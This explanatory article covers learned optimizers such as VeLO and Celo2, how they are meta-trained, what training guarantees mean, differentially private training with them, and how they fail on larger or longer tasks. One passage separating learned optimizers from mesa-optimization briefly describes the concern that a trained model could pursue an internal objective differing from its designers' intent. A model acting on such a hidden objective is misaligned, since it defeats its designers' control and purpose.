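# Guarantees for models trained by learned optimizers

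## How a learned optimizer trains a model

Most neural networks are trained with an update rule that a person wrote, such as gradient descent or Adam. A learned optimizer is a trained neural network, usually a very small one, that replaces this rule. It takes in statistics about the model being trained and outputs a change for each of that model's weights. Papers in the field often call the model being trained the "optimizee", though "target model" is a plainer name.

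The idea dates from the early 1990s and took its present form in 2016, but it is still mainly a research subject. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) notes that hand-designed optimizers remain dominant in practice. Researchers are still interested because a rule fitted to data might train models faster than any rule a person would think of. But nobody chose the rule's contents, so nobody can vouch for them as one can for a formula. How much this matters depends on how much of the training procedure is learned, which in recent systems is surprisingly little.

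### Gradient descent and Adam

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by means of a large collection of numbers, its weights. Training begins with random weights. A loss function compares the network's outputs on a batch of examples with the desired outputs and returns one number, which is lower when the match is better. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

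wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

Gradient descent updates a model's weights by the rule wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηgₜ, where w stands for the weights, g for the gradient of the loss, t for the step number and η for the learning rate, a small constant that a person picks. For a model with a single weight and the loss (w − 3)², the gradient at w = 0 is −6. With η = 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. Real training repeats this step many thousands of times on millions or billions of weights. Each step uses a fresh random batch of data, so each gradient is a noisy estimate.

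One learning rate for all weights works badly when some gradients are a thousand times larger than others. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, handles this by keeping two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ
vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²
wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η mₜ / (√vₜ + ε)

(The full version also corrects for the averages starting at zero.) The first average, called momentum, smooths out noise. Dividing by the square root of the second average cancels the gradient's scale, so a weight whose gradient stays at 6 and one whose gradient stays at 0.006 both move by about η per step. The three lines specify the whole rule except for the values of its four constants.

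### A network in place of the formula

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes replacing gradient descent with a learned optimizer as a change to one function, U. Gradient descent subtracts U(g; α) from the weights, where U multiplies the gradient g by the learning rate α, its only adjustable number. A learned optimizer also subtracts U from the weights, but its U is a neural network with hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers. Besides the gradient, this network can take in the current weights, the loss, or a memory of earlier steps.

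An optimizer network that took in every gradient of a large model at once would have to be far larger than the model. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) avoided this by applying one small network to each weight separately. The network was an LSTM, which carries a memory from one step to the next, with two layers of 20 units. Every weight of the target model had its own memory, but all shared the same LSTM parameters. An optimizer built this way can train a model of any size, including models much larger than those it learned on. It updates each weight using only that weight's gradient history and has no representation of what the target model is for.

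The learned optimizer reduced the loss faster than gradient descent, RMSprop, Adam and Nesterov's method, each with a tuned learning rate, on random ten-dimensional quadratic functions and on a small digit classifier. It was trained on a classifier with 20 hidden units and still worked on one with 40, but it failed on one that used a ReLU activation function instead of a sigmoid.

Later designs mostly replaced the per-weight memory with hand-designed features: the weight's value, its gradient, averages of past gradients over several time spans, and Adam's average of squared gradients. A common form, which Huang and colleagues use as a baseline, outputs a direction d and a magnitude m for each weight. It changes the weight by λ₁ · d · exp(λ₂m), with λ₁ and λ₂ both fixed at 0.001. The exponential lets a small network produce steps of very different sizes.

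### Meta-training

Meta-training finds the optimizer's parameters with two nested loops. The inner loop is an ordinary training run. It draws a task (a dataset, a model architecture, a loss function and some starting weights), and the current optimizer trains that model for N steps. The outer loop scores the run with a single number, the meta-loss, and adjusts the optimizer's parameters so that the next runs should score better. The process then repeats with another task.

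Most work has used the average loss over the training run as the meta-loss. For VeLO, Metz and colleagues used the loss at the end of the run instead and got lower final losses. However, under VeLO the loss can plateau, or in extreme cases rise, during part of training. This is consistent with the meta-loss, which depended only on the final loss.

Adjusting the optimizer looks like a job for gradient descent again, this time with the derivative of the meta-loss with respect to the optimizer's parameters. The derivative exists, but it has to pass back through every step of the inner run. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, worked out the simplest case, in which the only thing to learn is a learning rate θ. The derivative of the loss after T steps then contains products of the form

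(I − θH⁽¹⁾)(I − θH⁽²⁾) … (I − θH⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss at each step. If the factors stretch some direction by 1.1 each time, a hundred steps stretch it about 14,000-fold, and real runs have thousands of steps.

The numbers explode because long training runs are extremely sensitive to their settings, which is a harder problem to fix. The same researchers trained a small network with Adam for 40 steps at learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, holding all randomness fixed. The runs started out together but ended at drastically different weights. In an example with one weight and two valleys in the loss, a slight increase in momentum carried the weight out of the first valley and into the second, so the plot of final loss against momentum had near-vertical cliffs. The derivative at a cliff is huge and gives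 little guidance on how to change the setting.

The standard remedy had been truncation, which cuts the run into short windows and differentiates within each. This keeps the gradients small, but they can be wrong. When Metz and colleagues meta-learned Adam's learning rate starting from 0.001, close to the best value, short windows moved the learning rate away from the optimum and made the meta-loss worse. Summed over the run, the truncated gradients were anti-correlated with the true gradient.

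Evolution strategies take another route and need no derivative of the run at all. The method adds random noise to the optimizer's parameters φ to make n slightly different copies, trains a model with each copy, records the meta-losses J, and combines them:

gradient ≈ (1 / nσ²) Σᵢ J(φ + εᵢ) εᵢ

Each εᵢ is one random perturbation and σ is its typical size. Perturbations that raise the meta-loss get more weight in the sum, so the outer loop steps away from them. In practice, the estimator uses each perturbation twice, once with each sign, which reduces the noise. The result is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a smoothed meta-loss, which averages the meta-loss over nearby optimizers and so turns its cliffs into slopes.

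This method takes a lot of compute because every perturbed copy has to complete a training run before the outer loop can take one step. Persistent evolution strategies, which Paul Vicol, Luke Metz and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published in 2021, use truncated training segments without biasing the gradient estimate. The outer loop adjusts the optimizer after each short segment, but the target model continues from where it was, and the method keeps a running sum of all the perturbations that have affected it so far. The estimate therefore accounts for the delayed effects of earlier perturbations.

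Whatever the estimator, meta-training pushes down an average over sampled tasks. It places no condition on any single task, or on any single step.

### From VeLO to Celo2

In 2018, Metz and colleagues produced a learned optimizer, a network of about a thousand parameters, that trained small image classifiers in less clock time than tuned hand-designed methods. By their account, it was the first learned optimizer to do so. That optimizer was specialized, while VeLO, four years later, was an attempt to build a general-purpose one through scale. Its designers meta-trained it on a vast range of machine-generated tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computation (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning) on one to four thousand chips over four weeks. For each weight tensor, a block of weights such as one layer's matrix, an LSTM with 512 units generates the parameters of a tiny network that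 computes the change to each weight in the block. VeLO has no learning rate to set and learns its own schedule of large and small steps. The user does have to fix the length of the run in advance, because VeLO takes the fraction of the run already completed as an input.

On a benchmark of 83 small tasks, VeLO always beat Adam with a tuned learning rate. On about half of the tasks, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. But *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) reports an independent evaluation on the MLCommons optimizer benchmark, in which VeLO had a critical setting that needed tuning for each problem, did not necessarily find better solutions than its competitors, and was not faster. The two sets of results need not conflict, since the 83 tasks resembled the ones in meta-training and the MLCommons tasks are larger. Together, though, they largely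 undermine the claim that scale alone had settled the matter.

Since then, researchers have instead reduced the compute needed for meta-training and made the learned part smaller. The 2025 paper *Celo* treats the compute used to meta-train VeLO as a barrier to further progress, and its own optimizer needed 24 GPU-hours. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, reduced this to 4.5. They used four very simple meta-training tasks, in which a small network trains for between 100 and 2,000 steps to classify images from four standard datasets, each image shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. To add variety, they rescaled the target model's weights at random by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. The resulting rule trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a task about a million times larger, without becoming unstable.

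Much of this came from reducing what the network controls. The earlier Celo learned its own step-size schedule, and Moudgil and colleagues attribute its failure on large tasks to that. In Celo2, the user sets the learning rate. Huang and colleagues then improved the meta-training. They restart most inner runs from states saved late in training, where learned optimizers tend to go wrong, and they train the network to imitate a hand-designed optimizer before training it to improve on one.

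The newest design, from *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026), restricts the network further. The optimizer stores averages of past gradients over separate time spans, and a network of about 37,000 parameters sets only how much of each average to use. Every update is therefore a weighted sum of gradients the run has already produced. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours.

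### Celo2 line by line

Celo2's published algorithm has ten lines. It runs once per training step, after the gradients are in.

| Line | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Updates the running averages of the gradients | Hand-written |
| 2 | Creates an empty container for the new weights | Hand-written |
| 3 | Starts a loop over the weight tensors | Hand-written |
| 4 | Assembles a list of features for each weight | Hand-written |
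| 5 | Runs the small network on the features to get a raw change for each weight | Learned |
| 6 | Orthogonalizes the raw change | Hand-written |
| 7 | Divides the result by its root-mean-square size | Hand-written |
| 8 | Multiplies by the learning rate, subtracts from the weights, applies weight decay | Hand-written; the user sets both constants |
| 9 | Puts the new tensor in the container | Hand-written |
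| 10 | Returns the new weights and running averages | Hand-written |

The running averages in line 1 are similar to Adam's. Three are averages of the gradient, with decay constants 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and one is an average of the squared gradient, with decay constant 0.95. Further averages cover whole rows and columns of each weight matrix, a memory-saving technique from the optimizer Adafactor. Line 4 combines these with the weight and its gradient, and the code then rescales each feature across the tensor so that its typical size is one.

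Only line 5 contains anything learned in meta-training. The network has two hidden layers of eight units and a single output, and is adapted from an earlier design with 197 parameters. Moudgil and colleagues also tried the two-output form with the exponential magnitude, but it did worse.

Line 6 treats the raw changes for a layer as a matrix and uses five rounds of the Newton–Schulz iteration to push its singular values, the factors by which it stretches different directions, toward a common size. Without this step, a few dominant directions can take up most of an update. Line 7 divides the result by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. The learning rate then fixes the typical size of the learned part of the step, regardless of the size of the network's output, and a simple bound follows from this. The division also helps performance. On a small language model,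 the final loss was 3.812 with the normalization and 3.961 with raw outputs. Line 8 applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly toward zero.

Even line 5 does not apply to every weight. In the recommended configuration, a version of Adam updates the one-dimensional tensors and, in language models, the embeddings (the tables that turn words into numbers). Moudgil and colleagues also offer a variant that uses the learned rule for every weight, which is stable but performs less well.

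One comparison in *Celo2* comes close to isolating what the learned line contributes. Muon is a hand-designed optimizer from 2024 that orthogonalizes ordinary momentum. A slightly rescaled Celo2 differs from the version of Muon in the test only in that it orthogonalizes the network's output instead of momentum. On a language model with 124 million weights, Celo2 was ahead for most of the run but finished only about 0.0005 lower, with a loss of 3.35588 against Muon's 3.35636. Better meta-training widens the gap somewhat. Huang and colleagues' version of Celo2 beat Muon at 30 million and 124 million weights, though Muon came out ahead at 1.3 billion.

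### Use in late 2026

The easiest way to try a learned optimizer is PyLO, an open-source library for PyTorch, the most widely used deep learning framework. Janson, Thérien and colleagues presented the library at the MLSys conference in 2026. Their paper, *PyLO*, describes VeLO as "seldom used" and attributes this to practical obstacles: the existing code was built around meta-training, it ran in the less common JAX, there was no standard place to share trained optimizers, and each step was slow. With PyLO, a user replaces the line of code that creates Adam with one that creates VeLO, and the library downloads VeLO's parameters from the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository of models.

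VeLO's update is still slower than Adam's. For a language model with 355 million weights on one GPU, computing the loss and gradients took about 590 milliseconds per step. Adam's update added 20 milliseconds and VeLO's added 284, down from 2,379 before the library's low-level code was rewritten. The update takes up a smaller share of each step with larger batches or more GPUs. For a smaller model on four GPUs, a full training step took 13% longer with VeLO than with Adam.

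VeLO slightly outperformed tuned Adam on a language model, with a loss of 2.89 against 2.91, and on a standard image-recognition task, with an accuracy of about 78.4% against 77.2%. Another learned optimizer, µLO, diverged partway through the image run, long past the 1,000 steps of its meta-training. Rankings also shift from test to test. Across twelve small tasks, Choi and colleagues measured an average gain over Adam at its default settings of 5.3% for their own optimizer and 4.5% for VeLO, while Celo2, in its recommended configuration, came out 6% below Adam. Plain gradient descent with momentum, a hand-written optimizer, gained 3.7% once they had tuned it for each task.

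Companies that do not publish their training methods may still be using learned optimizers. The published work consists of research prototypes and a working library, with modest advantages in some settings.

### Related ideas with similar names

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has its own hand-written update rules, and researchers have meta-learned replacements for several of them. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of doing so. Learned Policy Gradient replaces the rule that turns rewards into changes of behaviour. Learned Policy Optimisation replaces only one term of the loss function, the penalty that keeps a new policy close to the old one, and leaves the optimizer unchanged. OPEN is a learned optimizer in the full sense, with extra inputs for problems specific to reinforcement learning,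 such as neurons that have stopped responding. All three methods use the same two nested loops but differ in which part of the training procedure the outer loop learns.

Lion is a borderline case. It came from an automated search that evaluated about 30,000 candidate programs per run, but it is a short formula with no neural network, so researchers can read and analyse it as they would Adam.

The similar vocabulary makes it easy to confuse learned optimizers with mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself searches through possible plans or answers for ones that score well on some internal objective. Evan Hubinger and colleagues coined the term in the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They were concerned that training might produce such a model without anyone intending it, and that its internal objective might differ from the one the designers had in mind.

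A learned optimizer is separate from the model it trains. Engineers install it deliberately, and it changes the model's weights only during training. The loss it works to reduce comes from outside the optimizer. A network like Celo2's, which has two layers of eight units, does not search. It maps a handful of features to one number, and the surrounding loop carries out the other steps of training. Mesa-optimization would take place inside the model being trained, when that model runs. A model trained with either Adam or Celo2 could turn out to be a mesa-optimizer.

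## What a guarantee promises and what it depends on

The choice of optimizer does not determine what the finished model will do, so a claim that a training method is "safe" or "stable" needs to be made specific. A guarantee states a property, the range of cases in which it holds, and the assumptions behind the proof. "Adam converges" states only the property. A complete version would also specify the loss functions it covers and conditions such as a limit on the noise in the gradients.

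Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, set out their guarantees in this form. Their system makes learned changes to the internal states of a network already in use, and returns the original network's output whenever a checker cannot confirm a bound. The bound is that no class may lose more than a fixed share of its original probability:

p_new ≥ e^(−H) · p_old

With H = 0.1, a class that had a probability of 50% keeps at least 45%. This guarantee holds for every class and every node of the input graph. It depends on valid bounds on the network's remaining layers and on correct arithmetic, but not on the quality of the learned changes. The chance that a change makes predictions noticeably worse is estimated from sampled cases, so it has its own entry and assumptions. A final row lists what the researchers do not claim, including any bound on accuracy.

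### Five properties

Claims about learned optimizers usually concern one of five properties.

| Property | Statement |
|---|---|
| Bounded step | No single update changes the weights by more than a fixed amount |
| Permitted weights | The weights stay in a permitted set, such as all values between −1 and 1 |
| Convergence | Training approaches a point where the gradient is zero or the loss is lowest |
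| Good average performance | Over a stated distribution of tasks, the average loss after training is low |
| Acceptable behaviour | The finished model's outputs meet a stated condition on stated inputs |

Most users care about acceptable behaviour, which does not follow from any of the others. For example, if the target model is a spam filter, acceptable behaviour might mean letting through 99% of legitimate mail and stopping 90% of spam.

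Limiting the size of each step doesn't ensure that the steps reduce the loss. If Adam's updates all had the opposite sign, they would obey the same size limit while driving the loss up. Small steps can also add up to a large change, since a weight that moves by up to 0.001 per step can move by 50 over 50,000 steps.

A filter can be useless even when all its weights lie in the permitted range of −1 to 1. If every weight is zero, for example, every message gets the same score, so the filter blocks everything or nothing. Keeping the weights in a permitted set would be enough to guarantee an acceptable filter only if someone had also proved that every point in the set gives one, and that proof would be about the model rather than the optimizer.

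Convergence is defined relative to the loss. Suppose one bank sends a twentieth of the legitimate mail, and the training labels mark all of that bank's mail as spam. An optimizer that finds the exact minimum of the loss will produce a filter that blocks the bank's mail. This can happen even if the optimizer took small steps, kept the weights in the permitted set, and has an excellent record on other tasks.

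A low average loss can hide a failure on one task. An optimizer that reaches a loss of 0.1 on 99 tasks and 5 on the hundredth, which may be the spam filter, has an average loss of about 0.15.

### The trusted part and the replacement test

The trusted part of a system is the code and assumptions that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. A mistake elsewhere can ruin the model but cannot make the guarantee false. With a learned optimizer, the main question is whether the optimizer's network belongs to the trusted part.

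One way to check whether a guarantee depends on the optimizer is to replace the optimizer with an arbitrary function that takes the same inputs and returns the same kind of output, and recheck the proof. If every line still holds, the guarantee does not depend on the optimizer. Any line that fails relied on some property of the optimizer.

A guarantee of convergence fails this test, because a function that always returns zero never moves the weights. A guarantee of average performance also fails, because measurements of one optimizer are not evidence about another. A guarantee that the weights stay within a permitted set can pass if hand-written code moves them back into the set after each step. A guarantee of acceptable behaviour can pass if its proof uses only the finished model.

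Whether a guarantee still holds can depend on how much of the optimizer is replaced. Celo2's bound on the step holds if only the small network on line 5 is replaced, because line 7 rescales whatever the network outputs, but it doesn't hold if all ten lines are replaced. Even in the first case, the bound depends on an unstated assumption that the network's outputs are finite. In the code that Moudgil and colleagues published, line 7 scales each entry by a factor computed from the whole matrix, so a single "not a number" value, the computer's marker for an invalid calculation, gives every weight in the matrix an invalid update. An arbitrary function could output such a value, so the bound needs either an explicit assumption that the outputs are finite or a check that they are.

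### Differential privacy

Differentially private training is a widely studied guarantee that passes the replacement test, as long as the optimizer has no other access to the data. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a randomized procedure. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they are identical except that one has a single extra record. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set S of possible results,

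Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the whole training run, and its result is the final set of weights. With ε = 1, adding or removing one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. This is a property of the training procedure, and nobody can confirm it by inspecting one finished model, because it is defined by comparing the probabilities of results on two different datasets.

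Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide from Google, recommend a δ far below one divided by the number of records. They put the usual limit for ε in deep learning at 10, which allows one record to change an outcome's probability by a factor of about 22,000. Read literally, this bound is close to vacuous (true but too loose to rule out anything of interest). They argue, however, that even a weak formal guarantee has advantages.

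A guarantee's scope matters as much as its ε. If a "record" is one training example, the guarantee covers single examples rather than people. The same guide describes a case where each user contributes up to 20 examples and training satisfies ε = 2 per example. The resulting guarantee for a whole user is ε = 40, which allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

### Clipping and noise

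The standard method is DP-SGD, in the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) gave it in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. It changes how the gradient is calculated and leaves the rest of training alone. Ordinary training averages the gradients of all examples in a batch. DP-SGD first shortens any example's gradient gᵢ that is longer than a limit C:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C)

It then adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise to every entry, and divides by the batch size L:

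g̃ = (1/L) · (Σᵢ ḡᵢ + noise), where the noise in each entry has standard deviation σC

Suppose C = 1 and an example's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. Clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. However unusual the example is, adding or removing it changes the sum by at most 1. With σ = 4, the noise in each entry is typically four times as large as that, so it is hard to tell from the noised sum whether the example was included. A direction shared by the gradients of hundreds of examples can still stand out from the noise.

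The clipping has to act on each example's gradient separately, before the gradients are averaged. Celo2's code limits gradient entries to between −1,000 and 1,000, but only after averaging, when one extreme example may already have changed the batch gradient enormously.

### Why any optimizer can use the noised gradients

Two theorems extend the guarantee from one noised gradient to a whole training run. The post-processing theorem covers calculations on a private result. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and f is any function chosen without looking at the data, then f(M(D)) is also (ε, δ)-differentially private. This is because f(M(D)) lands in a set S exactly when M(D) lands in the set of results that f sends into S, and the definition already covers every set of results. If f is random, the same argument applies to each outcome of its randomness.

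The composition theorem covers repeated use of the same data. In its basic form, it adds up the ε's and δ's of the separate steps. Abadi and colleagues developed a tighter method of accounting, the moments accountant, which remains valid when each step depends on the noised results of earlier steps. In their example, with 10,000 steps, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and batches of 1% of the data, the best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34 and the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26. The tighter analysis lowers the factor e^ε from about 11,000 to 3.5 without changing the training run.

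With these theorems, the argument for an arbitrary optimizer has four steps:

1. Training starts at weights w₁ that do not depend on the private data. Clipping and noise make the first gradient g̃₁ private.
2. The optimizer computes w₂ from w₁, g̃₁ and its own memory. By post-processing, w₂ is private.
3. The next gradient depends on the data again, and on w₂. Clipping and noise protect it whatever w₂ is, and composition covers g̃₁ and g̃₂ together.
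4. After T steps, the final weights are a function of g̃₁ to g̃_T, so post-processing covers them as well.

No step depends on how the optimizer turns gradients into weights. Ponomareva and colleagues describe ordinary gradient descent as post-processing of this kind, and note that the same clipping and noise give private versions of Adam and Adagrad. *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* (2025) describes private Adam as the usual Adam update applied to a noised gradient. A learned optimizer can use the noised gradient in the same way.

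The trusted part is therefore the code that computes, clips and adds noise to the gradients, the random number generator, the accounting, and the code that draws batches. Drawing batches is easy to get wrong. Abadi and colleagues' analysis assumes that each example enters each batch independently at random. In practice, as they acknowledge, programmers usually shuffle the data and split it into batches, which is faster but doesn't satisfy that assumption.

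Differential privacy does not guarantee that the model works. In *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy*, Bu and Liu (2025) tested D-Adaptation and Prodigy, two hand-designed methods that set their own learning rates. Without noise, an image classifier fine-tuned on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 reached accuracies of 86% and 89%. With clipped and noised gradients at ε = 1, both methods fell to 0.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Training with a hand-chosen learning rate reached about 80% at the same privacy level, so the noise alone does not explain the collapse. Bu and Liu suggest that noise distorts the estimates these methods use to set the learning rate. A learned optimizer meta-trained only on ordinary gradients could well have the same weakness.

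### The loss as a second channel

VeLO does not fit the argument because it takes in the training loss as well as the gradients. Metz and colleagues gave it running averages of the loss over ten time spans, along with the lowest value each average has reached. From these, the code computes features that are near −1 when the loss is falling and near 1 when training is diverging, and feeds them to the LSTM that helps set the step size. If an engineer added noise only to the gradients, the loss would still come directly from the private examples. Step 2 of the argument would then fail, because w₂ would no longer depend only on private results.

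Under the replacement test, an arbitrary function that receives the loss as an input could copy the exact loss into one of the model's weights. Someone who knew all the other records could then use that weight to work out whether a particular unusual record was in the data. VeLO is very unlikely to do anything so blatant, but ruling it out would require analyzing the network, which the proof was meant to avoid.

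Bu and Liu dealt with the same problem in GeN, a hand-written rule that chooses a learning rate by measuring the loss at a few nearby settings of the weights. They point out that this violates differential privacy even when noise is added to the gradients. To show how much information a step size can carry, they describe a method in which every step follows a random direction independent of the data. The data determine only how far to move along it, forwards or backwards, yet the method can fine-tune language models with 13 to 60 billion weights.

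Their remedy is to clip and noise the loss as well:

L̃ = (1/B) · (Σᵢ min(Lᵢ, R) + noise), where the noise has standard deviation σ_L · R

B is the batch size, Lᵢ is the loss on one example and R is the clipping limit. A low limit distorts the average, while a high one requires more noise, so Bu and Liu set R close to the most recent noised loss. The repair uses only about 1% of the privacy budget because the loss is one number, while a gradient has an entry for every weight. Raising the gradient noise by about 1% makes up for it.

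The same repair should work for VeLO, but with somewhat more noise. Bu and Liu's method can work with only three noised losses every ten steps, while VeLO uses a loss at every step. By their formula, keeping to the same share of the budget would take a little under twice as much noise on each loss. The noise would also tend to push VeLO's running minimums below the true loss, with unknown effects on its behaviour. Giving VeLO a constant instead of the loss would close the channel completely, but might make it a much worse optimizer.

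Celo2 does not have the same problem, although Moudgil and colleagues' pseudocode lists the loss as an input to line 1. In their code, the update function receives only the gradients, the weights and the stored averages, and none of the network's features involves the loss. An engineer who rebuilt Celo2 from the pseudocode could introduce a channel that the original lacks.

| What enters the update | Optimizer | Private once the gradients are noised? |
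|---|---|---|
| Gradients and their running averages | Both | Yes |
| Current weights | Both | Yes, by post-processing |
| Fraction of the run completed | VeLO | Yes, it does not depend on the data |
| Training loss and its averages | VeLO | No, it needs its own clipping and noise |
| Learning rate | Celo2 | Only if the choice did not use the private data, or was itself private |
| The optimizer's own parameters | Both | Only if meta-training did not use the private data, or was itself private |

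The need to tune Celo2's learning rate complicates its use on private data. Moudgil and colleagues generally tried seven values on each task and kept the best, but choosing among the seven runs also reveals something about the data. Bu and Liu cite a result for one form of repeated search: if each run satisfies ε-differential privacy, with δ = 0, the whole search satisfies 3ε-differential privacy. VeLO avoids this additional privacy loss because it has no learning rate to tune.

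Private data can also leak through parts of training other than the optimizer. Ponomareva and colleagues single out batch normalization, a layer that rescales each example using averages over its batch. One example can then change the gradients of all the others in the batch, so clipping each gradient no longer limits that example's influence. They also mention that tokenizers, the programs that split text into units for a language model, can leak information if they are built from the private text.

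### Published work on learned optimizers and privacy

Very little published research combines learned optimizers with differential privacy, and there seems to be no study that trains a model with VeLO or Celo2 on noised gradients. The theorems imply that these optimizers could be used this way, but how well they would perform is unknown.

The closest case is *Gradient Transformer* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026). An organization fine-tunes a small language model on its private data and sends the total change in the weights to a service provider. The provider's network, trained on pairs of small and large models fine-tuned on the same public data, converts this into a weight change for a much larger model. The conversion happens once, after the small model has finished training, so the network is not a learned optimizer that updates a model step by step. But the same privacy argument applies.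 If the small model's training was differentially private, post-processing extends the guarantee to the large model, whatever the network does. Without clipping and noise there is no such guarantee, even though the provider never handles the private data, because the weight change was computed from that data.

Other work is less closely related. *Differentially Private Meta-Learning* (2019) protects the data used in meta-learning, but it learns shared starting weights rather than an update rule. Each task runs noisy gradient descent on its own data and passes on only the result. A similar arrangement might protect the data used to meta-train a learned optimizer, which would matter if that data included hospital records, for instance. *Adaptive Clipping for Privacy-Preserving Few-Shot Learning* (2025) is a little closer. Its private method adjusts the learning rate and the clipping limit during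 meta-learning, but its update rule is not a neural network.

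## Failures outside the tasks the optimizer was trained on

A learned optimizer may fail on a task that is larger, runs longer, has noisier gradients, or uses a different kind of model or data than the tasks it was trained on. Training may diverge, with the loss climbing until the numbers overflow. It may also plateau, or finish normally but produce a worse model than Adam would have. This last failure is the hardest to notice because detecting it requires training the same model with Adam for comparison.

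### Larger models

Learned optimizers have long had trouble with models larger than those they were trained on. *A Generalizable Approach to Learning Optimizers* (2021) notes that even the latest learned optimizers at the time struggled with slightly wider networks on the same task. VeLO works on much larger models, but it also has a limit. Metz and colleagues used it to train vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, in three sizes. VeLO matched or beat a heavily tuned Adam on the smallest but fell behind on the versions with 300 million and 650 million weights. Training was unstable on a language model with 8 billion weights, and VeLO made less progress per step than an untuned Adafactor despite using batches four times as large. Metz and colleagues put the limit at roughly 500 million weights. Few of the meta-training tasks used models even a twentieth of that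 size.

They found one cause in a smaller language model, with 100 million weights, where many VeLO runs diverged. The activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, kept growing until the computer could no longer represent them precisely. A very small weight decay stopped the divergence, but it added a setting to tune to an optimizer that was supposed to need no tuning.

*Train Small, Generalize Large* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of width. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If every input equals 1 and every weight rises by 0.001, the sum rises by 0.128 with 128 inputs and by about 8.2 with 8,192. A step size that suits narrow layers can be far too large for wide ones. In the paper's experiments, activations in the wider networks blew up after some steps. Ordinary learned optimizers either diverged within 1,000 steps, the length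 of their meta-training runs, or made little progress.

Thérien and colleagues' remedy, µLO, uses the maximal update parametrization, a set of scaling rules that other researchers developed for hand-designed optimizers. µLO divides the update to each hidden layer by the layer's number of inputs, and adjusts the starting weights and the output layer to match. With these rules and meta-training on networks of three widths, the final loss kept falling as the test networks got wider. µLO also did better than ordinary learned optimizers on networks five times deeper and runs 25 times longer than those in meta-training. The theory does not explain those two gains, which Thérien and colleagues call purely empirical. Even for width, their proof uses a simplified set of inputs and follows an analysis of the first training step.

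### Longer runs

*A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2022) describes a small learned optimizer that was meta-trained to reduce the average loss over 2,000 steps and diverged when it ran past step 2,000. VeLO, which was meta-trained on runs of up to 20,000 steps and then fine-tuned on runs of up to 200,000, has a similar weakness much later in training. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, it gave a better result in 46,000 steps than the usual optimizer did in 184,000, and it stayed well ahead in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than the usual optimizer and worse than in its own shorter runs.

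Huang and colleagues explain such failures by the accumulation of errors. If the optimizer makes an error εₙ at step n, the weights at a later step m differ from their ideal values by approximately

Σₙ Cₙ,ₘ εₙ

where Cₙ,ₘ describes how an error at step n carries forward to step m. Late steps inherit all the earlier errors, yet meta-training covers them least. Celo2's meta-training drew run lengths between 100 and 2,000 steps on a logarithmic scale. Half of the runs therefore ended before about step 450, and only about a sixth of all training steps came after step 1,000.

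Short-horizon bias is a separate problem, which would remain even if the optimizer learned its short tasks perfectly. The update rule that gives the lowest loss after a few steps is often a poor choice for a long run. Yuhuai Wu and colleagues analysed this in 2018. In a small example, two weights have the loss ½(w₁² + 0.01w₂²) and start at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 10. The gradient for w₁ includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The whole starting loss of 0.5 comes from w₂, which needs large steps because the loss is nearly flat in that direction. But large steps also let the noise move w₁ away from its minimum.

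| Learning rate | Expected loss after 1 step | Expected loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49995 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.518 | 0.065 |

Meta-training on one-step runs would produce a rate of about 0.01, which leaves most of the loss in place after 1,000 steps. The higher rate increases the loss at first because the noise has an immediate effect, while progress along the flat direction takes hundreds of steps. The same bias appeared in real training in the 2018 experiment, where short windows moved Adam's learning rate away from its best value. *A Generalizable Approach to Learning Optimizers* also reports it in methods that adjust the learning rate during a run by differentiating the loss. Even persistent evolution strategies provide no information about steps beyond the end of the longest meta-training run.

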